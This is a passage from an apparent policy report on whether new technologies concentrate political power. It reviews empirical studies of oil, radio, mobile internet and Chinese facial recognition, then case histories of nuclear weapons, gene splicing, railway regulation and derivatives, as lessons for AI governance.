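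Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that comparisons between countries can mislead. For example, if a country has had corrupt courts for two centuries, investors build few factories there, so oil makes up a large share of its economy. The same courts do little to restrain its rulers. A researcher who compared it with a country that has honest courts would wrongly conclude that oil had left its rulers unrestrained. They therefore assembled data from 1800 to 2006 and followed each country as its income from oil and minerals rose and fell. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they became more dependent on resources. In a draft of the study, Haber and Menaldo (2008) also found no sign that resource dependence made transitions to democracy less complete.

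Following each country over time solves one problem, but it can miss an effect that keeps a country from changing. Suppose a monarchy finds oil and remains a monarchy for the next eighty years. Comparing the country with its own past shows no effect of oil, because its level of democracy never changed. Yet it might have become a democracy without the oil. Researchers therefore need to distinguish the claim that oil makes a country less democratic from the claim that it keeps an autocracy from becoming democratic.

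Defenders of the oil curse theory can also answer that ownership of the oil changed. Foreign companies controlled much of the developing world's oil until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s, so governments received far less of the revenue before then. If oil strengthens rulers mainly when they collect the money themselves, an average over two centuries will greatly understate its recent effect.

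In his review *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross writes that many puzzles remain and that progress depends on new data, including data from within countries. The incentive that Drago and Laine describe is plausible, but its historical effect on democracy is still in dispute.

### Radio before and after the Nazi takeover

A study of German radio comes closer than the oil research to isolating the effect of control. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy until 1933, the government broadcast pro-government, anti-Nazi political news. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places that could receive radio with places that could not. Reception depends on factors such as the distance to a transmitter and the hills in between, so otherwise similar towns could differ in whether people could listen.

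From 1930, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people had access to radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the Nazis took control of the stations in time for the last competitive election that March, after which the broadcasts helped them. In an earlier version of the study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues report that one month of Nazi radio completely undid the negative effect that earlier broadcasts had had on the party's vote.

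Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio propaganda helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

Engineers did not choose transmitter sites at random, so places with good reception may have differed from the rest in ways that affected how they voted. Nazi violence and arrests also disrupted the campaign of March 1933, and if they were worse in places with good reception, they could account for some of the reversal. However, differences between towns that change slowly, such as wealth or religion, can't explain why the effect changed direction in a month. The transmitters and most of the listeners were the same, so the change in who controlled the radio is the most likely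 explanation.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Unlike radio, which carries messages from a few broadcasters to many listeners, the internet lets anyone with a phone publish. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied how governments' popularity changed as 3G, the first widely used form of mobile broadband, spread around the world. They combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people approved of their government less as 3G access increased.

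Guriev and colleagues found that the spread of mobile broadband lowered approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet. Where the internet was free but the government censored newspapers and television, approval fell more than average, presumably because people learned more that was new to them. In the few countries with the least corruption, better access raised approval. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes as mobile broadband spread. Populist parties that attacked the establishment gained votes, while other opposition parties did not.

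A fall in approval can be a sign that oversight is improving. After the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. Guriev and colleagues find that 3G helped expose real corruption. The European results are harder to judge, because approval surveys can't show whether populist parties accepted more or less oversight once in office.

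Companies may build mobile networks first in richer regions, where people's opinion of the government may be changing for reasons other than internet access. Researchers can address this with an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. They then study only the part of the cause that comes from the instrument. Guriev and colleagues used data on lightning strikes as their instrument. Lightning damages electrical equipment, so a region with frequent storms may get mobile internet later for reasons unrelated to politics.

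It is less certain that internet censorship itself explains the difference between censored and uncensored countries, because governments that censor the internet also differ from others in many other ways. In particular, their citizens may be afraid to criticise the government to a survey interviewer. Fear seems unlikely to be the full explanation, though, since the effect was strongest in countries that censor the press but not the internet, where people are probably also afraid.

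### Facial recognition and protest in China

The Chinese government restricts what people can read and also buys facial-recognition technology for its police. A 2018 contract, for example, required a company to supply a police department in Heilongjiang province with a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected data on nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They also counted 9,267 instances of unrest, including protests, demands and threats, in news reports from 2014 to 2020.

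Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition. They measured changes in standard deviations, which are based on how much a quantity usually varies. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police might have been planning the purchases anyway, so the researchers also used local weather as an instrument, because it affects whether a protest takes place on a day when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

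Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble. Places that own a lot of it could therefore have more protests even if it prevents many. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually leads to more unrest. When the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rose by about 0.92 standard deviations in prefectures where the police owned an average amount of facial recognition. Where they owned one standard deviation more of the technology, it rose by only about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was about half, rather than a quarter, where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect.

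These percentages describe how strongly unrest responds to the weather. In average weather, extra facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest. The technology seems to stop some outbreaks from growing, but these results don't show that it removes a quarter of all protest.

The main weakness is that purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, were not close to random. A prefecture that bought a lot of it may also have had stricter or more competent officials. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no similar effect on unrest. Past unrest didn't explain the result either. These checks make the finding more credible, but the estimate isn't very precise, and in two of the four main versions of the analysis it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. If some protesters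 moved from a heavily watched city to a neighbouring one, the study would also exaggerate how much protest the technology prevented.

The finding most relevant to the technology view is that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of those they did hire worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government recruits to control its population. But the reduction was only partial. People still had to act on the system's output and make arrests, and they could refuse.

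Beraja and colleagues also found that the police purchases helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first contract from a police agency in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of this software was for private customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded some of the technology's development, and the technology made repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

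In a follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. The imports coincided with a broader decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This doesn't show that the imports caused the decline, since a government already dismantling courts and silencing critics has reason to buy surveillance equipment.

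### What depends on control

Several of these technologies had political effects, but the direction or size of the effect depended on who controlled them. The German case is the best evidence for this. Control changed while the technology stayed the same, so the case comes close to a test of institutions alone, and the result favours the institutional view. The findings on censorship also support that view, but less strongly. The Chinese study covers only one political system, so it can't show what facial recognition would do under independent courts and a free press.

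The radio study supports the institutional premise that incentives, laws and the existing distribution of power determine how people use a technology. It gives less support to the premise that good institutions could contain advanced AI. Radio had been slowing the Nazis' growth, but it began to help them once Weimar's institutions lost control of it. Losing control of a more powerful technology does more damage. A supporter of the technology view could accept everything in the study and conclude that societies should avoid building systems that would be so useful to whoever captured them.

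The best evidence for the technology view comes from the railways and the Chinese police. In both cases, a new technology changed the number of people a government needed, which selectorate theory attributes to political institutions. But the railways increased that number, so history gives no reason to think that new technology always makes rulers less dependent on their people. Supporters of the technology view therefore have to show that AI in particular will do so.

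The army data also provide evidence that railways and nationalism interacted. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough indicator of nationalism, on the theory that governments instil national loyalty through mass schooling. Literacy was associated with larger armies only in countries with extensive railways, where the government could feed the soldiers it recruited. This interaction had good statistical support in three of the four versions of the analysis they tried. Because railways and nationalism were joint causes, it would be a mistake to ask what share of the mass army was due to each.

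### From tools to systems that replace people

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that modern democracies depend on an unusual set of conditions that may not last. None of these studies can test that argument directly, because none covers a government that could do without most of its people. Radio needs announcers and engineers, and an oil state needs soldiers to guard the wells. The estimates therefore describe how technologies affect political power while governments still need people.

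A small effect in that range may be a poor guide to what happens outside it. In the earlier example, an unlawful order needs all 20 officers to comply and succeeds about 12% of the time. If machines replace two of the officers, the figure rises to 15%. A researcher who saw only that change, and assumed that replacing each further pair would add about three points, would predict about 41% once machines had replaced all 20. If the machines always obey, the real figure would be 100%.

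Extending the early data in a straight line could also overestimate how many people AI will replace. Automated systems usually take over the easiest tasks first, so the early fall in police hiring may level off when the remaining work involves arguing with crowds, searching buildings or persuading witnesses to talk.

Control may also work differently when the technology replaces staff. When the Nazis took over German radio, they needed people to run it and had to replace or intimidate anyone who resisted. If AI systems ran a ministry or a police force and obeyed whoever held the right credentials, a new controller could have orders carried out immediately, without replacing or intimidating staff. The radio study would then understate how much damage a change of control could do. But a system trained to refuse unlawful orders could make such a takeover harder than it was in 1933.

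Even excellent data on advanced AI might not settle these questions quickly. All of these methods compare places or periods that a technology affected more with ones it affected less. For example, Chinese prefectures bought facial recognition at different times, and German towns differed in how well they could receive radio. If many governments adopt similar AI systems within a few years, researchers will have few unaffected countries to use for comparison. Comparisons between regions may also miss effects that reach every region at once, such as a nationwide fear of protesting, because they measure only the differences between regions.

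## Case histories of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering

Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering both alarmed the scientists who first worked on them, and many people expected each to advance faster than the institutions of the time could manage. Case histories can show what governments tried and what went wrong, but not what would have happened otherwise. There was only one nuclear arms race, for example, so researchers have nothing to compare it with. Luck therefore remains a possible reason why the worst outcomes didn't occur.

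### Government ownership of the atom

American lawmakers spent nearly a year on a new atomic energy law rather than leaving the technology to existing agencies, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Army backed the first bill and helped draft it, but Congress and eventually President Truman rejected it for giving the military too much power, an objection that many atomic scientists had pressed. The version Truman signed in August 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency in charge of both military and peaceful nuclear technology.

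The law went far beyond ordinary regulation. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Another section, in NSA's *New Laws*, barred patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing patents of that kind with compensation. Companies such as General Electric ran plants under contract but didn't own the material they made.

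This arrangement lasted eight years. By 1954, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*, the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect, and the Republican majority on Congress's atomic energy committee favoured private ownership of nuclear facilities. A new law let companies own reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to both promote the nuclear industry and police its safety, and critics complained that promotion usually won. Congress split the agency in 1974. Even an institution designed for a new technology had developed a familiar conflict of interest once it had a private industry to promote.

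### Why the Baruch Plan failed

An American law couldn't stop other countries from building bombs. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, forwarded a plan for international control that a board of consultants under David Lilienthal had written. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan's central idea, an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work in atomic energy. According to a history of the report by Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the consultants doubted whether inspections could work. Inspectors at a national uranium plant would have to judge whether its managers were secretly diverting material. If the Authority alone could own such plants, the existence of a national one would prove a violation.

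Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to negotiate, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added a provision that no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working under Baruch's plan, but under Gromyko's it would have given them up before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Neither side compromised, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

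Some scholars blame the terms of the offer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. But better terms might not have helped. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and the Soviet bomb project was already under way. American support wasn't firm either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that it may be "tenuous and cynical".

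The institutional view doesn't explain this failure well. The bomb created a need for a world authority, and the two strongest states wouldn't submit to one. No working world authority had decayed or fallen under an industry's influence beforehand.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

Governments then settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which a 2026 post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes as a much weaker body that carried out "partial measures". Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) traces the agency to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. It relies on inspections, the method that Lilienthal's consultants had distrusted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection, in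 return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. SIPRI counts nine nuclear powers today (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

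We shouldn't credit treaties with the whole difference between Kennedy's figures and the number of countries that built nuclear weapons. He gave the figures as a warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he was describing what might happen "unless we are successful". Nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without the treaties.

Scarce material helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that bomb-makers need, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. But scarcity doesn't explain why West Germany, Japan and Sweden, which all had the necessary industry, never built bombs. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Sweden gave up a weapons programme. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South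 Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon their weapons programmes.

The inspectors had a mixed record. India made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq belonged to the treaty throughout the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, governments strengthened the system by agreeing on broader inspection rights. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and let inspectors check. Scarce material and inspection probably achieved more together than either would have alone, because inspectors need something to look for that a government can't easily hide, and scarcity wouldn't have stopped a rich country that nobody was watching.

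It is harder to judge how safe the existing arsenals have been. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years would be about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war would be only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so they are weak evidence that deterrence and treaties work well. Avoiding war has also sometimes depended on individuals. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

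The institutions are now weakening. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the treaty's 191 parties failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The United States had gone to war with Iran in February, saying it wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, and Iran hadn't let inspectors visit sites that American aircraft bombed in 2025. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) adds that negotiators had already deleted a call for Russia and the United States to replace New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. SIPRI estimates that the world has 12,187 warheads and expects the long decline since the Cold War to reverse. If more countries build bombs in the next decade, while uranium is as hard to enrich as before, that will suggest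 institutions did more to limit the spread of bombs than the scarcity of enriched uranium did.

### The bomb and the American presidency

Who controls nuclear weapons within a state is a separate question from how many states have them. Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb changed the American constitution in practice. In a passage quoted in a review on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2010), he writes that it created a state of permanent crisis and secrecy and turned Congress into "an executor of the executive". The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion while only a few members of Congress knew its purpose, and Wills thinks later presidents ran much of national security in the same way. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Bomb Power’ by Garry Wills*, he warns that powers accumulated by the executive are "not easily reversed".

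Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, makes an argument closer to the technology view in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs the consent of the many people who must fight it. A president can start a nuclear war without either. Scarry quotes Richard Nixon's remark that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. She concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that countries must eliminate them, since no reform of the command system would restore the people's consent.

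The legal history is more complicated than either book suggests. The President and the Bomb points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often cited as the basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, covers who physically holds them and doesn't mention their use. Presidential control began partly as a restraint on generals. Truman's government left nearly all the bombs with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission because it feared that the military might use them too soon. From Eisenhower's time the armed forces held most of them, but could use them only with the president's direct or delegated authority.

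Speed is a popular explanation for leaving the decision to one person, but it makes sense only for retaliation, since a missile can cross from Russia to the United States in about half an hour. The Christian Science Monitor doubts that all 535 members of Congress could share the decision. But Congress would have time to debate an American first strike, and presidents already controlled the bomb when aircraft took hours to deliver it. Members of Congress have introduced bills to require a declaration of war before any first use, and none has become law. In Winner's terms, the bomb may require a strict chain of command, but not one person at the top of it. Pakistan, at least on paper, gives the decision to a council of civilian and military leaders.

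Other critics say that presidents were gaining power anyway. Coffey, in *Bomb Power*, a review of Wills, quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark that war strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense. Lincoln ordered a naval blockade in 1861 before Congress had met, and Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain fifty destroyers in 1940 without asking for a vote. Powers (2010), in *Garry Wills, Bomb Power*, describes Wills's wonder that presidents took the country into Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf and Iraq on their own authority. That description fits Korea well but the others less well, because Congress passed resolutions authorising force in all three, though it hasn't formally declared war since 1942.

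Reviewers also criticized the book itself. Bernstein, in *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills’ ‘Bomb Power’*, lists factual errors in its first 26 pages, and Westbrook (2010), in *Arming the president*, calls the book a dud. Small errors don't refute the main argument. A more serious weakness is that the bomb, the Cold War and America's first large peacetime army all arrived within a few years of each other, so a history of one country can't easily separate their effects.

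Congress still votes on funding and authorising force in conventional wars, and in 1973 it passed a law to limit undeclared wars, though it rarely enforces that law. But a president can launch nuclear weapons without a vote or a new appropriation. The bomb probably explains this authority and some of the secrecy around it, while older trends explain more of the undeclared wars than the bomb does.

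Nuclear weapons gave presidents much less power at home than abroad, because they are useless for running a ministry or arresting an opponent. Nixon could have destroyed the Soviet Union in August 1974, but he couldn't stop Congress from removing him, so he resigned. In his last weeks in office, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. People who fear AI-enabled coups worry that AI could do the work of both the commanders and the ministry. If they are right, the danger from AI is greater than the nuclear case suggests.

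### The pause on gene splicing

Genetic engineering began in university laboratories, so biologists made the early decisions about how to control it. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy DNA that researchers had spliced into them, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

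In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, all laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause.

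They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines weren't law, but a university that broke them could lose its grants.

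NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research within three years of issuing them and later exempted most experiments, partly because of new evidence. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in people, and bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that lobbying by scientists and the prospect of commercial profit also mattered. These explanations are compatible, because scientists who stood to gain from weaker rules could also have been right about the risk.

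The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and within two years its scientists and their partners had made human insulin in bacteria. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none, so NIH could only invite companies to comply. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that covered private laboratories, and Britain made notification compulsory for industry as well as universities in 1978.

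This is close to a comparison of the same technology under different laws. Neither Britain nor the United States had a serious recombinant DNA accident in those years, so the gap in the American rules did no visible harm. That supports the view that the early experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared, but it doesn't show that voluntary rules are enough for a dangerous technology, because these rules were never tested on one.

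The pause was also easier to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and many of them depended on the same public funder. The organisers helped by keeping biological weapons off the Asilomar agenda, so the meeting did not have to deal with people who wanted to do harm.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting, bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action, as the Soviet Union could at the time.

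The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that became part of a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Its scientists worked on making plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment that Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to postpone. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. An American-led team then mapped the Sverdlovsk cases and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

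The technology made it easier to cheat on a ban on biological weapons. A weapons programme can grow bacteria from a tiny sample, in tanks much like those of a vaccine factory, so inspectors have no equivalent of a uranium plant to look for. But the lack of inspection was also a political choice. Civilian factories can make chemical weapons too, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of every stockpile its members declared. Negotiators spent years on a similar system for biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

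Small groups that sought biological weapons have mostly failed because they lacked practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, nobody died because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The difficulty of acquiring this skill has limited biological weapons roughly as the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium has limited nuclear ones. No treaty maintains the limit on skill, and an AI system that could supply the missing skill would weaken it.

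### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Supporters of the nuclear analogy usually start with hardware. Advanced chips are scarce and come from a few suppliers, so governments could perhaps track them as they track enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, develop this idea but also describe its limits. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who steals 25 kilograms of uranium has enough for about one bomb, but a stolen model can be copied a thousand times. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* adds that models spread so cheaply that treaties may be too slow to control them. The comparison with enriching uranium therefore fits training a frontier model better than using a copy of one, which is more like growing bacteria.

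Critics also object that a bomb has one purpose, while AI is useful to almost every business, so a broad ban would cost far more. They add that states built the bomb, but companies are building AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that international organisations are often badly suited to private participants and sometimes hostile to them. Critics also see less agreement about the danger of AI. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities, and that later technologies may not give such a visible warning before governments have to act.

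Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a reason to avoid proposals that would lock in one country's lead, and the IAEA's weaknesses suggest what an AI agency would need to do differently. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives no reason to be confident that similar institutions would succeed with AI. The reasons why nuclear methods won't transfer to AI could equally be reasons why no methods will.

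The years before Hiroshima may be a closer match for AI than the years after it. Hatz cites a study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone knew whether a bomb would work, with limited or ambiguous success. Hatz's review also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Ord infers that an AI project couldn't safely postpone its safety research until just before it reached powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave it little time.

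Genetic engineering offers a more hopeful model, but AI lacks most of the conditions that helped. Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar worked partly because most of the scientists were in public institutions, and that it would be harder to repeat once companies dominated a field. AI researchers have taken similar steps. A 2017 conference at Asilomar produced a list of principles for AI, and a 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months, but the leading companies kept training. They had competitors and investors to think about, and no single funder could cut off their money. But only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government that wanted to enforce a pause would have fewer organisations to watch than NIH did.

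The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear weapons under government ownership, and some people now propose to nationalise AI companies. Public ownership kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, but it also put them under one elected official, the president, and Congress had little say over their use. Nationalising AI companies would carry the same risk. If Congress modelled a law on the 1946 Act, it would have to decide at the start who may use the AI systems and who may refuse an order to use them, which the 1946 Act never settled for nuclear weapons.

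## Case histories of railways, derivatives, airliners and social media

AI comes mostly from companies, whereas nuclear weapons and gene splicing came out of government projects and university laboratories. People who hold the institutional view therefore tend to prefer commercial precedents, where they blame the harm on private power or weak oversight. Four of the best known are American railways, over-the-counter derivatives, the Boeing 737 MAX and social media. Such a case supports the institutional view most strongly when somebody warned of the harm in time and an authority had the legal power to prevent it but didn't use it. It supports the technology view when competent officials used the powers they had and still couldn't prevent the harm.

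### Railway rates and the first federal regulator

American farmers began complaining about railway rates in the 1860s. Railways charged more in towns with only one line, where shippers had no other railway to use. The Wabash railway, for instance, charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Some large shippers also got secret refunds. In 1869 the writer Charles Francis Adams Jr. warned that railway companies were becoming more powerful than the states that had chartered them.

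These prices came from high fixed costs as well as greed. A railway has to pay for its track however little it carries. In an invented example, a line carries 50,000 tons a year, its track costs $100,000 a year, and each ton costs another $1 to carry. An average price of $3 a ton covers its costs. If competition pushes the price down to $1 for half the freight, the railway has to charge $5 a ton for the other half, which comes from towns with no second line. Railways therefore had a stronger reason than most earlier businesses to overcharge customers who had no alternative.

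The states acted fairly quickly. Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin limited what railways and grain elevators could charge, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press. In Chicago, nine firms had jointly fixed the price of storing grain, as the University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case* explains, and farmers across the Midwest had to send their crops through those firms' elevators. Illinois passed its warehouse law in April 1871, according to the text of *Munn v. Illinois* on OpenJurist. Munn, an elevator owner, argued that the law took his property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld the law by 7 votes to 2 on 1 March 1877, reasoning that owners of businesses the public depends on must accept some public control. It upheld state limits on railway rates the same day.

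But most of the money was in long journeys. In 1886, in a case about the Wabash railway's charges at Gilman, the Court ruled that a state couldn't regulate the price of a journey that crossed its borders. Only Congress could, and it had hardly used that power. The House had passed a railway bill in 1874, but the Senate didn't pass it. The Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887. It required reasonable and public rates, banned secret refunds, and restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first independent federal regulator.

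The Interstate Commerce Commission had little authority over railways for its first two decades. Railways won 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905, and in 1897 the Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress granted that power in 1906, more than thirty years after the House first tried to regulate railways.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways had wanted a federal regulator all along. As Harbeson (1967) explains in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, this reversed the accepted account, in which farmers and other shippers demanded protection and the railways bitterly resisted. The railways had tried to keep prices up through pools, which were agreements to share out traffic, but members kept cheating. Kolko thought the railways hoped a government agency would impose the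 discipline they couldn't impose themselves. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian retelling, dates their interest in federal regulation from 1877 and adds that state rules varied too much to stabilise rates on long routes.

Kolko's evidence has not held up well. Bradley and Donway, in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, call it "surprisingly weak". According to a summary on the free-market blog MasterResource, they object that he took railway managers' statements at face value, although the managers made them under threat of legislation. A manager who expects Congress to pass some law has good reason to praise a mild one. Bradley and Donway are criticising an argument that was useful to their own side, since many of their libertarian readers liked Kolko for making regulation look like a corporate scheme. MasterResource also quotes the railway historian Maury Klein, who judged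 that critics had "pretty thoroughly demolished" this version of capture.

The Act is better evidence than the managers' statements, because it banned pools, the arrangement they most wanted to protect. The commission did not begin as a captured agency by Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires policy to move towards the industry's interest. Kolko's description fits the commission's later history better. Congress let it set minimum rates in 1920 and put interstate trucking under its control in 1935, which helped protect railways from a cheaper competitor.

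The history of the railways therefore partly supports both views. Congress had the power to act but didn't use it for years, which fits the institutional view. But state governments that were willing to act couldn't control a network that extended beyond their borders, and Congress had to invent a new kind of agency.

### Derivatives and the 2008 financial crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. When people trade derivatives on an exchange, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects deposits from both in case one can't pay. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts between two parties, and before 2008 outsiders often didn't know how much either had promised. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) warned in May 1994 that the sudden failure of one large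 dealer could spread losses through the financial system and leave taxpayers with the bill.

The best-known warning came from Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). On 7 May 1998 the CFTC (1998) announced a "concept release", a request for comments that an agency may publish before it proposes any rules. The document, the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), asked whether existing regulation still suited the market. By then contracts were outstanding on a notional $29 trillion, according to *Lessons Learned*, a teaching case about Born. (Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate payments, and they usually have far less than that at risk.)

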